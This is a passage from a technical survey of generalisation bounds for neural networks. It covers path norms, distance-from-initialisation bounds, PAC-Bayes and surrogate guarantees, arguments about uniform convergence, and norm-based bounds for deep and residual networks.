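With far fewer than 167,000 examples, a learner will miss most of the 100 parities and have an error of order 0.01. With more examples it can find them, but it still cannot learn an average of several hundred parities. If $k$ is chosen to be the hardest for each $n$, the error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms, until $k$ approaches the total number of parities. A single parity does not get harder as $n$ grows, and once the learner has identified it, the only remaining error is in estimating its size.

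Likewise, describing one unit neuron to accuracy $t$ requires only its $d$ weights, so the log covering number is about $d\ln(1/t)$, compared with $t^{-p}$ for the whole ball. Balancing this against the information in $n$ examples gives an error of order $d\ln(n)/n$ when the target is known to be one neuron.

### Localisation around a sparse target

A learner can sometimes benefit from a target's simplicity without being given that information in advance. For example, suppose the fixed features are all 161,700 three-bit parities, and the learner fits their weights by least squares, with the sum of the weights' absolute values limited to at most 1. The target is one of these parities, with weight 1.

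If the fit gives the correct parity a weight of $1-\eta$, the other weights can add up to at most $\eta$. The difference between the fit and the target then has total weight at most $2\eta$. The largest correlation of the noise with any of the features is about $\sqrt{2\ln(323{,}400)/n}\approx5.04/\sqrt n$. By the inequality for least squares, the mean squared error $\delta^2$ therefore satisfies

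$$\delta^2\;\le\;2\times2\eta\times\frac{5.04}{\sqrt n}\;\approx\;\frac{20\,\eta}{\sqrt n},$$

if we ignore the difference between averages on the sample and in the population.

Since $\eta$ is never usefully larger than 1, the global argument stops at $\delta^2\le20/\sqrt n$. The local argument adds that the parities are orthonormal, so an error of $\eta$ in one weight contributes at least $\eta^2$ to $\delta^2$. Hence $\eta\le\delta$, and dividing by $\delta$ gives $\delta\le20/\sqrt n$, or

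$$\delta^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{406}{n} .$$

For an error of 0.01, the global bound requires about 4 million examples and the local one about 41,000.

This gain depends on the limit being tight. If the weights may add up to 2, the fit can keep the correct parity at full weight and spread another unit of weight over hundreds of others. The hard averages then matter again, and $\eta\le\delta$ no longer holds. Using a penalty instead of a limit removes the need to know the target's norm. If the penalty's coefficient is at least four times the largest noise correlation, the total weight on wrong parities is at most three times the error in the correct weight, and the $1/n$ rate holds again.

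Individual ReLU neurons do not have this separation. Two neurons with nearly equal weights have nearly equal outputs, so a fit can move a lot of output weight from one to the other with almost no effect on the error. The step $\eta\le\delta$ fails, and localisation over the whole ball, as in the previous subsections, improves the exponent only from 0.5 to 0.507 at $d=100$.

### Counting active neurons

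Limiting the number of active neurons recovers the faster rate for targets that need only a few. The proof by Ma and Yang contains a bound of this type. They minimise the squared error over networks with $L$ hidden layers, at most $S$ nonzero parameters and parameters of size at most $B$. Up to constants and a factor for the noise, the excess risk is at most

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{S\,L}{n}\,\ln^2(nSB),$$

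where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error of the best such network as an approximation of the target. For a target of bounded spectral norm, $\varepsilon^2$ is of order $S^{-1-2s/d}$ up to logarithms, and choosing $S$ of order $n^{d/(2d+2s)}$ gives the minimax rate. The optimal network is therefore small. For $d=100$, $s=2$ and a million examples, $S$ is about 900, ignoring logarithms.

If $K$ neurons represent the target exactly, then $\varepsilon=0$ and $S$ is at most $K(d+2)$, so the bound decreases as $Kd/n$ up to logarithms, but the logarithms are large. For one neuron with $d=100$, $B=1$ and a million examples, $S/n\approx0.0001$, but the squared logarithm multiplies this by about 340. The result is 0.035, compared with about 0.002 for the norm-based quantity $\sqrt{\ln(2d)/n}$. Ignoring all other constants, the parameter-based quantity becomes smaller than the norm-based one only at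 about 800 million examples.

For the three-bit parity, counting the information needed to specify the network gives a much smaller sample estimate than the norm does. The parity's smallest-norm representation has four neurons with 20 nonzero parameters in total. Specifying which inputs the neurons use and the size of each weight, accurately enough for a mean squared error of 0.1, takes about 115 units of information. With noise of variance 1, this corresponds to roughly a thousand examples, ignoring constants, while the norm-based guarantee requires 4.3 million for a gap of 0.1.

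Weight decay alone does not guarantee few enough neurons for a useful bound. Parhi and Nowak's theorem on sparse solutions ensures that some minimiser has at most $n-(d+1)$ neurons, apart from its linear part. With nearly $n$ neurons, $Kd/n$ is close to $d$ and the bound is vacuous. To get a useful bound, we have to limit $K$ during training or observe that the trained network has few active neurons. If we rely on the observed count, the guarantee needs a union bound over the possible values of $K$, as it does for norms known only after training. Limiting $K$ in advance makes the minimisation a search over sparse networks, which for parities soon becomes impractical as the number of relevant bits grows.

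## Norms and bounds measured on trained networks

Whether a norm-based bound falls below 1 for a particular network depends on the network's norm after training, which we can measure. According to E and colleagues, the best a posteriori bounds from earlier work on real two-layer networks were of order 100,000.

### Path norms with and without a penalty

E and colleagues tested whether a penalty on the path norm helps. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10,000 neurons on two binary classification tasks. One was to distinguish two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the other was to decide whether a handwritten MNIST digit was below 5. The table gives averages over five runs. Its last column gives the norm itself, which is the measured ratio multiplied by $\sqrt n$.

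| Data | Examples | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Path norm / $\sqrt n$ | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | no | 100% | 84.5% | 58 | 5,800 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | no | 100% | 70.5% | 507 | 5,070 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | yes | 91.0% | 72.0% | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | no | 100% | 98.8% | 58 | 14,200 |
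| MNIST | 60,000 | yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 | 66 |
| MNIST | 100 | no | 100% | 78.7% | 162 | 1,620 |
| MNIST | 100 | yes | 100% | 74.9% | 0.41 | 4.1 |

The penalty reduces the norm by a factor of 200 to 1,200, while test accuracy changes by less than four percentage points, rising slightly on CIFAR-10 and falling slightly on MNIST. Ordinary gradient training therefore finds solutions with a small norm and similar accuracy on these tasks when the loss includes the penalty.

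The ratio in the table leaves out constants and logarithms. For CIFAR-10 images, which have $d=3{,}072$ pixel values, the a posteriori bound multiplies the ratio by $4\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}\approx16.7$. The result is about 2.5 for the penalised network trained on 10,000 examples. This bound is still vacuous, because the loss is half the squared error of an output between 0 and 1 and so never exceeds 0.5. A network of path norm 14 would need about 250,000 examples to bring the bound below 0.5, and one of path norm 5,800 would need about 38 billion.

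The a priori theorem doesn't cover these runs either, because it requires a penalty coefficient of at least $\lambda_n$ and the runs used a tenth of that. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, $\lambda_n$ is 0.167. A network that always outputs zero has an average loss of $\frac14$ on balanced labels, so with a coefficient of $\lambda_n$ no minimiser could have a path norm above $0.25/0.167\approx1.5$. The network in the table has almost ten times that norm, so a coefficient large enough for the proof would probably have prevented a good fit.

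### Why unpenalised networks have large norms

Much of the norm is there before training begins. E and colleagues drew the output weights from a Gaussian with variance $2/m$ and the input weights from one with variance $2/d$. The average absolute value of a Gaussian is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the expected path norm at the start is

$$m\,d\cdot\frac2\pi\cdot\sqrt{\frac2m}\,\sqrt{\frac2d}=\frac4\pi\sqrt{md} .$$

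This is about 7,100 for CIFAR-10 and 3,600 for MNIST. The unpenalised norms in the table are between about 0.45 and 4 times these values. On CIFAR-10, training on a hundred times as many examples raised the norm by only 14%, which also suggests that the norm depends little on the data.

These initial weights contribute almost nothing to the function. The neurons' output weights have random signs, so their contributions largely cancel, and for pixel values between $-1$ and 1 the root mean square output of the initial network is at most $\sqrt2$. The path norm adds up absolute values, so this cancellation doesn't reduce it. Training changes the neurons enough to fit the labels, but without a penalty nothing in the loss removes the initial weights.

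The formula also predicts that the initial norm grows with the square root of the width. In the experiments, the ratio of path norm to $\sqrt n$ increased with width for unpenalised networks but was almost constant for penalised ones. E and colleagues also varied the size of the initial weights, using 100 training examples. Test accuracy was much more stable with the penalty, and the penalised networks were always clearly better when the initial weights were large.

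### Measuring distance from the starting weights

If the initial weights inflate the norm without affecting the fit, we can try to measure only what training changed. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the path norm with

$$\kappa=\sum_{k=1}^m|a_k|\,\|w_k-w_k^0\|_2 ,$$

where $w_k^0$ is the initial value of $w_k$. The output weights still count in full, since in practice they have about the same size as their distance from the start.

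For inputs of length 1, and activations and losses with slope at most 1, the generalisation gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\|a\|_2}{n}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(w_k^0\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all networks at once, by the same division of the failure probability that handles unknown path norms.

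The proof splits the network into its initial neurons and the changes in them:

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\sigma(w_k^0\cdot x)+\sum_k a_k\big[\sigma(w_k\cdot x)-\sigma(w_k^0\cdot x)\big].$$

The neurons in the first sum are fixed features, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the first term of the bound. The second sum is harder because we can't rescale each neuron to unit length and move its length into the output weight, as we did in the proof for the ordinary path norm. Doubling $w_k-w_k^0$ doesn't double the change in the neuron's output.

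Lei and Xie instead multiply and divide each change by the distance $\|w_k-w_k^0\|_2$. The products $|a_k|\,\|w_k-w_k^0\|_2$ add up to $\kappa$, and the remaining factor is the largest correlation between the random signs and a change divided by its distance. To bound this correlation, they sort the possible weights into shells around $w_k^0$, each with twice the outer radius of the one before. Within a shell the distance varies by a factor of at most 2, so they can replace it with the shell's inner radius, which loosens the bound by at most that factor. The contraction argument then removes the activation, and the initial neuron drops out because it is the same for every candidate.

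Each neuron has its own family of shells, but when many classes of functions are combined, the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The width $m$ therefore enters this part of the bound as $\sqrt{\ln m}$. Covering distances down to zero would take infinitely many shells, so the proof separately treats neurons that moved less than $\kappa/(\sqrt m\,\|a\|_2)$ from initialisation. Their total contribution is also of order $\kappa/\sqrt n$. The argument works for any activation of bounded slope, not only ReLU.

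Earlier bounds of this kind used the product $\|a\|_2\,\|W-W^0\|_F$, where $W$ is the matrix of input weights and $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $\kappa$ never exceeds this product, and it can be far smaller. For example, if all output weights are equal and only one neuron's input weights have changed, $\kappa$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, which is 512 for the widest network in the experiments below.

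Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for the class of ReLU networks with $\|W-W^0\|_F\le R_W$ and $\|a\|_2\le R_V$. Let $r_0$ be the length of the shortest initial weight vector $w_k^0$. If $R_W\ge r_0$, the complexity for inputs of length 1 is at least

$$\frac{(R_W-r_0)R_V}{4\sqrt2\,\sqrt n}+\frac{R_V}{2\sqrt2\,n}\Big(\sum_{k,i}\sigma(w_k^0\cdot x_i)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

which matches the upper bound for this class up to constants and logarithms when $R_W$ is well above $r_0$. The construction sets every output weight but one to zero and moves the shortest neuron to any weight vector of length up to $R_W-r_0$. This leaves a single free neuron, and linear functions then give the lower bound as in the previous section. Lei and Xie call the condition mild because it concerns only one neuron. With 1,024 inputs and initial weights of variance $2/1024$, though, $r_0$ is about 1.3 at a width of $2^{18}$,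 so the first term applies only if the class allows the hidden layer as a whole to move further than that.

### A bound below 1, and what it took

The bound was evaluated with all its constants on two easy tasks: telling handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST (13,007 images) and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). Network widths ranged from $2^6$ to $2^{18}$ neurons for MNIST and to $2^{17}$ for CIFAR-10, so the largest network had more than 200 million weights. The new bound stayed below 1 at every width on both data sets. None of the roughly seven earlier bounds in the comparison did, including the one for the ordinary path norm. The distance $\kappa$ was much smaller than the ordinary path norm and hardly changed with the width.

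We can work backwards from the formula to see how little these networks moved. For the MNIST task, one part of the bound is

$$\frac{2(2+\sqrt5)(\kappa+1)}{\sqrt n}\approx0.074\,(\kappa+1),$$

so a total below 1 requires $\kappa$ to be below about 12.5. The initial weights came from the Kaiming scheme, which in its usual form gives the two layers variances of $2/d$ and $2/m$. The ordinary Euclidean path norm then starts at about $1.6\sqrt m$, which is over 800 at the greatest width.

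The contribution of the initial neurons needs watching too. With these variances it equals $2(\|a\|_2+1)\sqrt{m/(dn)}$, or about 0.68 at width $2^{18}$ if the output weights keep their initial length of about $\sqrt2$. It would pass 1 at roughly twice that width. (Lei and Xie remark that this term does not increase with width under Kaiming initialisation. That is true if the input weights have variance $2/m$ instead of $2/d$ and $\|a\|_2$ stays constant.)

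Three features of the set-up help keep the number low. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after at most 20 passes over the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. All inputs had length 1. The bound applies to a *ramp loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a margin above 1, and falls linearly in between.

If we divide all the inputs by 30, the weights must grow 30 times as large to keep the same margins. But a network that stops training early need not reach a margin of 1, so its weights can stay close to their initial values. Scaling down the inputs then raises the training loss instead of the generalisation gap. For example, if a network classified every training example correctly with a margin of 0.3, its training error would be zero but its average ramp loss would be 0.7.

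The bound on the error rate is the training ramp loss plus the bound on the gap. An untrained network has $\kappa=0$ and the smallest gap bound, but its ramp loss is near 1. With two balanced classes, guessing gives an error rate of $\frac12$, so a gap bound just below 1 is far from showing that a network has learned anything. The result is still notable because it removes most of the dependence on width that made earlier bounds useless for very wide networks.

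### Whether norms track generalisation

A bound that is far too large can still be informative if networks with a smaller bound generalise better. The table at the start of this section includes a case where they did not. With 100 MNIST examples, the penalty divided the norm by about 400, but the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 21.3 to 25.1 percentage points.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different widths, depths, learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They then checked whether each of over 40 measures ranked the networks in the order of their generalisation gaps. Several norm-based measures tended to rank them in the reverse order, especially when the varied settings changed the amount of randomness in training. A product of the layers' spectral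 norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap. A plausible reason is that noisier training can move the weights further from their initial values and still produce a network that does better on new data.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that an average over many comparisons can hide a setting in which a measure fails completely. It proposes judging each measure by its worst performance across families of experiments. This stricter test suits a theory that is supposed to explain generalisation in every case.

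These correlations undermine the use of a norm to explain why one trained network generalises better than another, but they don't contradict the theorems. If the upper bound is 50 for one network and 5 for another, either network can still have the larger generalisation gap.

### An argument against uniform convergence

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that norm-based bounds can increase with the training set size $n$, because the weights grow fast enough to outweigh the bound's division by $\sqrt n$. They then constructed learning problems in which no uniform convergence argument can explain generalisation, even one that covers only the predictors that training produces.

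A simplified version of their linear example shows the mechanism. Each input consists of a signal coordinate $c\,y$, with $c=1/\sqrt{2n}$, and a vector $g$ of Gaussian noise in $100n$ dimensions whose squared length is about 1. Training takes one gradient step from zero and yields $w=\sum_i y_ix_i$, up to scale. On a new example the margin is

$$y\,w\cdot x=nc^2+y\,g\cdot\sum_i y_ig_i\;\approx\;\tfrac12\pm0.1 ,$$

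so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example the noise is correlated with itself, which adds $\|g_i\|^2\approx1$ and raises the margin to about 1.5.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the labels, gives a mirrored sample that was exactly as likely as the original. On the mirrored sample the correlation subtracts 1, so the margins are about $-\frac12$ and the classifier gets almost every example wrong. For a typical sample, therefore, the set of classifiers that training could have produced includes one, trained on the mirror image, that has almost no error on new data and an error rate near 1 on this sample. Any bound on the difference between the two error rates that holds for every classifier in the set must be close to 1.

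The norm-based guarantee was already vacuous for this problem. Examples of opposite classes can lie within $2c$ of each other, so any function with margin 1 has norm at least $1/c=\sqrt{2n}$, and the ratio of norm to $\sqrt n$ is at least 1.4 for every sample size. This happens because the signal weakens as $n$ grows. If we fix $c$ and add examples, $nc^2$ eventually becomes much larger than 1 and the classifier also classifies the mirrored sample correctly. The example therefore does not undermine guarantees for a fixed target of small norm, but it shows that good performance on new data need not come with a useful uniform bound.

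Replies to the argument weaken uniform convergence just enough to avoid the mirrored classifiers. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) study noisy linear regression and confirm that the usual two-sided bound over a norm ball cannot show any learning. They argue that a bound restricted to predictors with zero training error can still explain why the smallest-norm fit succeeds. This restriction excludes the mirrored classifier in the example above because that classifier gets the actual sample wrong.

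*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) keeps the uniform bound but applies it to a simpler surrogate of the trained predictor. In the example, deleting the noise weights from $w$ gives a surrogate that depends on only one coordinate, so its generalisation gap is easy to bound. This surrogate agrees with the full classifier on nearly all new inputs.

### Guarantees from PAC-Bayes, compression and surrogates

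The surrogate idea also produces numerical guarantees for networks in ordinary use. If a network $f$ gives a wrong answer, then either the surrogate $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\mathbb P(f\text{ wrong})\le\mathbb P(h\text{ wrong})+\mathbb P(f\text{ and }h\text{ disagree}).$$

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the first probability with a theorem suited to $h$ and estimates the second on examples that neither network has seen. These examples need no labels. The target networks were a convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, for all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The upper bounds on the error rate hold with 99% confidence.

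| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound for the target | $3\times10^8$ % | $4\times10^{21}$ % |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Measured test error of the target | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The norm-based figures are for deep networks, where the bound multiplies the norms of many layers, so they do not apply to two-layer networks. They still show the size of the gap between the approaches.

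A *PAC-Bayes* bound applies to a randomised predictor, which draws its weights from a distribution $Q$ each time. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average error on new data exceeds its average training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

where $P$ is a distribution chosen before seeing the $n$ examples and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$. If both are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $s$ in every weight and centres $w$ and $w^0$, the divergence is $\|w-w^0\|^2/(2s^2)$. So PAC-Bayes also measures a distance from a starting point, but relative to the amount of noise the network tolerates. Weights can move far at little cost if their exact values hardly matter.

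Bazinet and colleagues centred $P$ on a surrogate already trained on 20% of the MNIST training set, or 60–70% of the CIFAR-10 one, rather than on a random initialisation. The remaining divergence was only 4.7 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Compression bounds are similar, but use the number of bits needed to describe the predictor instead of the divergence. For these bounds, the surrogates were also first trained on 20% or 50% of the data, and the part of the description that counted towards the bound took up about 40 bytes. On CIFAR-10, that part barely improved the pretrained network, if at all.

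The simplest method gives the tightest result. It trains the surrogate on a random subset of the labelled examples and tests it on the rest, as in an ordinary held-out test. Testing the ResNet18 directly on the roughly 9,000 CIFAR-10 images used to measure disagreement, with their labels, would give an upper bound of about 6.5% on its error. The surrogate method is useful when labels are scarce, and it needs no change to the target network or its training. It explains less than a norm-based theorem would, because it doesn't connect the error to any property of the function to be learned.

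The contrast is less stark for two-layer networks. In *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, Biggs and Guedj (2022) derive PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with non-random weights, smooth activations and inputs of fixed length. The bounds are non-vacuous after plain SGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out that the main complexity term in a bound of this type contains the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices with no additional factor for width. However, the bound replaces the training error with an average over random weights. For deep networks, Ledent and colleagues find that norm-based bounds improve when training stays close to the initial weights, especially if it changes few of them, but remain vacuous by large margins.

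### Conditions that make a bound vacuous

Some of the causes lie in the target, and no change to training removes them:

- Inputs with different labels lie close together, so any function that separates them with a fixed margin has a large norm.
- The target oscillates quickly or depends on many inputs jointly, as with high-frequency waves and parities of many bits.
- There are too few examples for any norm. With the constants of the a posteriori bound and 3,072 inputs, even a network of path norm 1 needs about 4,500 examples.

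In other cases the target has a small norm and the trained network does not:

- The network is wide, and large initial weights survive training.
- The network fits noisy labels exactly, so its norm reflects the noise.
- The output layer fits the sample before the first layer has found useful neurons, as can happen with parities.
- Neurons with large weights cancel, and the path norm far exceeds the variation norm of the function they compute.

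Retraining with a norm penalty helps to show whether a large norm comes from training or is required by the target. On CIFAR-10 the penalty reduced the norm from 5,800 to 14 and test accuracy rose, so the large norm came from training. But the penalised network fitted only 87.4% of its training examples, and a function that classified all of them correctly with a good margin might need a much larger norm. If accuracy falls sharply under the penalty, the target may require a large norm, or the optimiser may have failed to find a small-norm solution that exists.

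## Networks with several layers

The two-layer proof reduces a whole network to its best single neuron, which works because each neuron depends only on its own input weights. Now take a network with $L$ hidden layers,

$$h_0=x,\qquad h_l=\sigma(W_l h_{l-1}),\qquad f(x)=a\cdot h_L .$$

All the neurons in the second layer take their inputs from the same first-layer neurons, so changing one weight in $W_1$ can change every later neuron. The output is linear in $a$ only while the earlier layers stay fixed, and we can no longer describe the network as a weighted sum of independently chosen features.

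We can ignore the sharing of neurons when deriving an upper bound on complexity. If we give each neuron its own copies of the neurons it uses, the network becomes a tree that computes the same function. The class of functions computed by trees therefore contains every function computed by the original networks, so any upper bound on its complexity also applies to the original class.

### Removing one layer at a time

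Suppose the absolute input weights of each neuron in layer $l$ add up to at most $r_l$, and the output weights to at most $r_{L+1}$. Let $R$ be the product of these limits. The two-layer proof removes one layer at the cost of a factor 2, which comes from the absolute value around the sum. Repeating it gives

$$\widehat R_n\;\le\;2^L R\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

The 2015 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues has an exponential factor of this kind. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoid it by bounding the average of an exponential. Write $\mathcal F_l$ for the functions that feed into layer $l+1$, and $r$ for the weight limit on the layer to be removed. Since $e^{|s|}\le e^s+e^{-s}$, for any $\lambda>0$

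$$\mathbb E\exp\Big(\lambda\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_l}\sum_i\varepsilon_i f(x_i)\Big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E\exp\Big(\lambda r\sup_{g\in\mathcal F_{l-1}}\sum_i\varepsilon_i g(x_i)\Big).$$

The 2 now stands outside the exponential. After $L$ layers it has become $2^L$, but taking the logarithm at the end turns this into $L\ln2$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

$$\widehat R_n\;\le\;R\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,(L\ln2+\ln(2d))}{n}} .$$

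For $d=100$ and the same $R$, increasing the number of hidden layers from one to ten raises this bound by 43% but multiplies the earlier one by 512. This bound is already smaller with one hidden layer, at $3.5\,R/\sqrt n$ compared with $6.5\,R/\sqrt n$.

### How a product of norms grows

In practice $R$ rarely stays the same as layers are added. For example, suppose a network receives four numbers between 0 and 1, copies them unchanged through $L$ layers and then averages them. It computes the same function for every $L$. The table gives the values of several measures for this network. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The last two rows use a quantity defined below.

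| Measure | $L=1$ | $L=5$ | $L=10$ | $L=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of largest absolute row sums | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 1 | 16 | 512 | 524,288 |
| Spectral complexity, reference zero | 3.3 | 25 | 67 | 184 |
| Spectral complexity, reference identity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Frobenius norm of the $4\times4$ identity matrix is 2, so each copying layer doubles the product. A network that averages its inputs in the first layer and then passes on only that average has a Frobenius product of 0.5 at any depth.

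Row sums also grow quickly when the weights have random signs. With Gaussian weights of variance $2/m$, a common initial scale for layers of width $m$, the absolute weights into a neuron add up to about $1.13\sqrt m$. For $m=100$, ten layers multiply the product of the row sums by about $3\times10^{10}$, although the signals passing through them stay roughly the same size.

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* replaces most of the large matrix norms with spectral norms. Its *spectral complexity* for weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_k$ and activations of slope at most 1 is

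$$R_A=\prod_{i=1}^k\|A_i\|_\sigma\;\Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^k\bigg(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\bigg)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm, and $\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$. The reference matrices $M_i$ are fixed before training. For inputs of length 1, the error rate exceeds the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$ by at most about $R_A/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a confidence term.

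The proof uses Maurey's sampling argument to replace each layer's output with the nearest member of a finite list. The layers above magnify the resulting error by at most the product of their spectral norms. Allowing a larger error in one layer shortens its list but leaves less room for error in the others, and the best division of the error between layers produces the powers $2/3$ and $3/2$. The sum in the bound is small if every layer stays close to its reference matrix, which makes the identity a natural choice for residual networks. The bound still contains the product of spectral norms, which is about 3,300 for twenty layers of spectral norm 1.5.

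### Summing over paths

A product of layer norms multiplies the largest weights of each layer even when no path connects them. Suppose one hidden neuron has input weight 100 and output weight 0, and another has input weight 0 and output weight 100. The network always outputs zero, but the product of its largest row sums is 10,000. The path norm is 0 here because it sums over complete paths from input to output, a definition that extends to any depth.

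The path norm can replace $R$ in the bound above. Starting from the first layer, we rescale each hidden neuron so that its absolute input weights add up to 1 and move the scale into its outgoing weights, which leaves the function unchanged. The absolute output weights then add up to the path norm and all other row sums are 1, so the product of row sums equals the path norm. Barron and Klusowski proved a bound of this form in 2019.

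Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, extend the path norm to networks with biases, several outputs, pooling, and *skip connections*, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Such networks may have no clear layers, so the proof removes neurons in groups according to whether they apply a ReLU, take a maximum or do nothing. For inputs bounded by 1 and a loss of slope at most $A$, the expected generalisation gap is at most

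$$\frac{4A\,r}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{D\ln\!\big((3+2P)K\big)+\ln\!\Big(\frac{3+2P}{1+P}\,d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}\Big)} ,$$

where $r$ limits the path norm, $D$ is the length of the longest path, $P$ counts the kinds of max-pooling, and $K$ is the largest number of values pooled at once. The theorem allows biases everywhere except in the max-pooling neurons, and it does not cover attention, the main component of transformers.

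We can compute the path norm in a single pass through the network. We replace every weight with its absolute value and every max-pooling step with a plain sum, set all inputs to 1, and add up the outputs.

Gonon and colleagues evaluated the bound on ResNets trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.27 million training images in 1,000 classes. For ResNet18, the factor multiplying the path norm and the slope of the loss is 0.088, or 0.060 with a sharper treatment of pooling. The bound would therefore be informative only if the path norm were about 10 or less. The actual path norm was $1.3\times10^{30}$, and for the deeper ResNets it exceeded the range of 32-bit numbers. Making the bound informative for ResNet18 by adding data alone would take roughly $10^{58}$ times as many images.

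Nineteen rounds of removing small weights and retraining reduced the path norm to about $10^{17}$. After each of the first eleven rounds, the network was more accurate on test images than the original, so good accuracy does not require a norm of $10^{30}$. Gonon, Riccietti and colleagues (2024) show in *Path-metrics, pruning, and generalization* that, for inputs bounded by 1, setting weights to zero changes the outputs by at most the resulting drop in the path norm. The drop here is so large that this bound gives no useful limit on the change in outputs.

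The bound is loose partly because it covers the worst case, in which every input activates every path at once. Summing squared path weights instead of absolute ones gives a norm of only 250 for ResNet18, but the theorem does not hold for that norm.

### Residual networks

The bounds so far are a posteriori. E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, prove an a priori bound for networks of the form

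$$h_0=Bx,\qquad h_l=h_{l-1}+U_l\,\sigma(W_lh_{l-1}),\qquad f(x)=u\cdot h_L .$$

Each block adds a correction to a signal that otherwise passes through unchanged. The *weighted path norm* multiplies a path's weight by 3 for every ReLU it crosses:

$$\|\theta\|_{wP}=\big\|\,|u|^\top(I+3|U_L||W_L|)\cdots(I+3|U_1||W_1|)\,|B|\,\big\|_1 .$$

The factor of 3 in the weighted path norm allows a proof of the complexity bound by induction. A neuron's inputs are earlier neurons and raw inputs. Removing its activation and the absolute value counts the complexity of the earlier neurons twice and that of the raw inputs once, for a total factor of at most 3. The norm already includes this factor, so the networks with weighted path norm at most $Q$ have complexity at most $3Q\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$, whatever their depth and width.

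To approximate a target of two-layer norm $V$, E and colleagues take a two-layer network with $Lm$ neurons and distribute them over $L$ blocks of width $m$. The residual network carries the input along unchanged and adds up the neurons' outputs block by block. Each path crosses at most one ReLU, so the weighted norm is at most $12V$. Comparing this network with a minimiser of the penalised loss, as in the two-layer proof, bounds the mean squared error by a constant times

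$$\frac{V^2}{Lm}+(V+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}}$$

plus a confidence term. With the paper's constants, $V=1$ and $d=100$, an error of 0.1 takes well over 100 million examples.

E and colleagues compare this bound with those that other norms would give. The second term grows like $2^L$ for the ordinary path norm and like $(Lm)^{3/2}$ for the spectral complexity. Both factors can be reduced. The exponential argument replaces $2^L$ with roughly $\sqrt L$. The factor $(Lm)^{3/2}$ comes from setting the reference matrices to zero, and if they are identity matrices instead, the same construction has a spectral complexity of order $V\sqrt{Lm}$.

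The weighted norm can also be the worse choice. If each of 50 blocks multiplies the sum over paths by 1.02, the ordinary path norm is 2.7 and the weighted norm is 18. With $d=100$, the toolkit's bound on the generalisation gap is about a quarter of the bound from the weighted norm.

*Nonlinear Weighted Directed Acyclic Graph and A Priori Estimates for Neural Networks* (Li, Luo and Ma, 2021) extends the a priori theorem to DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, and to other networks with suitable shortcuts. Li, Luo and Ma also report that a later version of the residual-network proof needs a factor of only 2 per ReLU. Both papers require the target to have a finite two-layer norm, so their theorems show only that depth does no harm, without establishing a benefit.

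### What composition gains

Depth helps when the target is a composition of simple functions. One example is the distance to the unit circle in the plane, which has no finite two-layer norm. With a second hidden layer we can write it as

$$\big|\,\|x\|_2-1\,\big|=\sigma(\|x\|_2-1)+\sigma(1-\|x\|_2).$$

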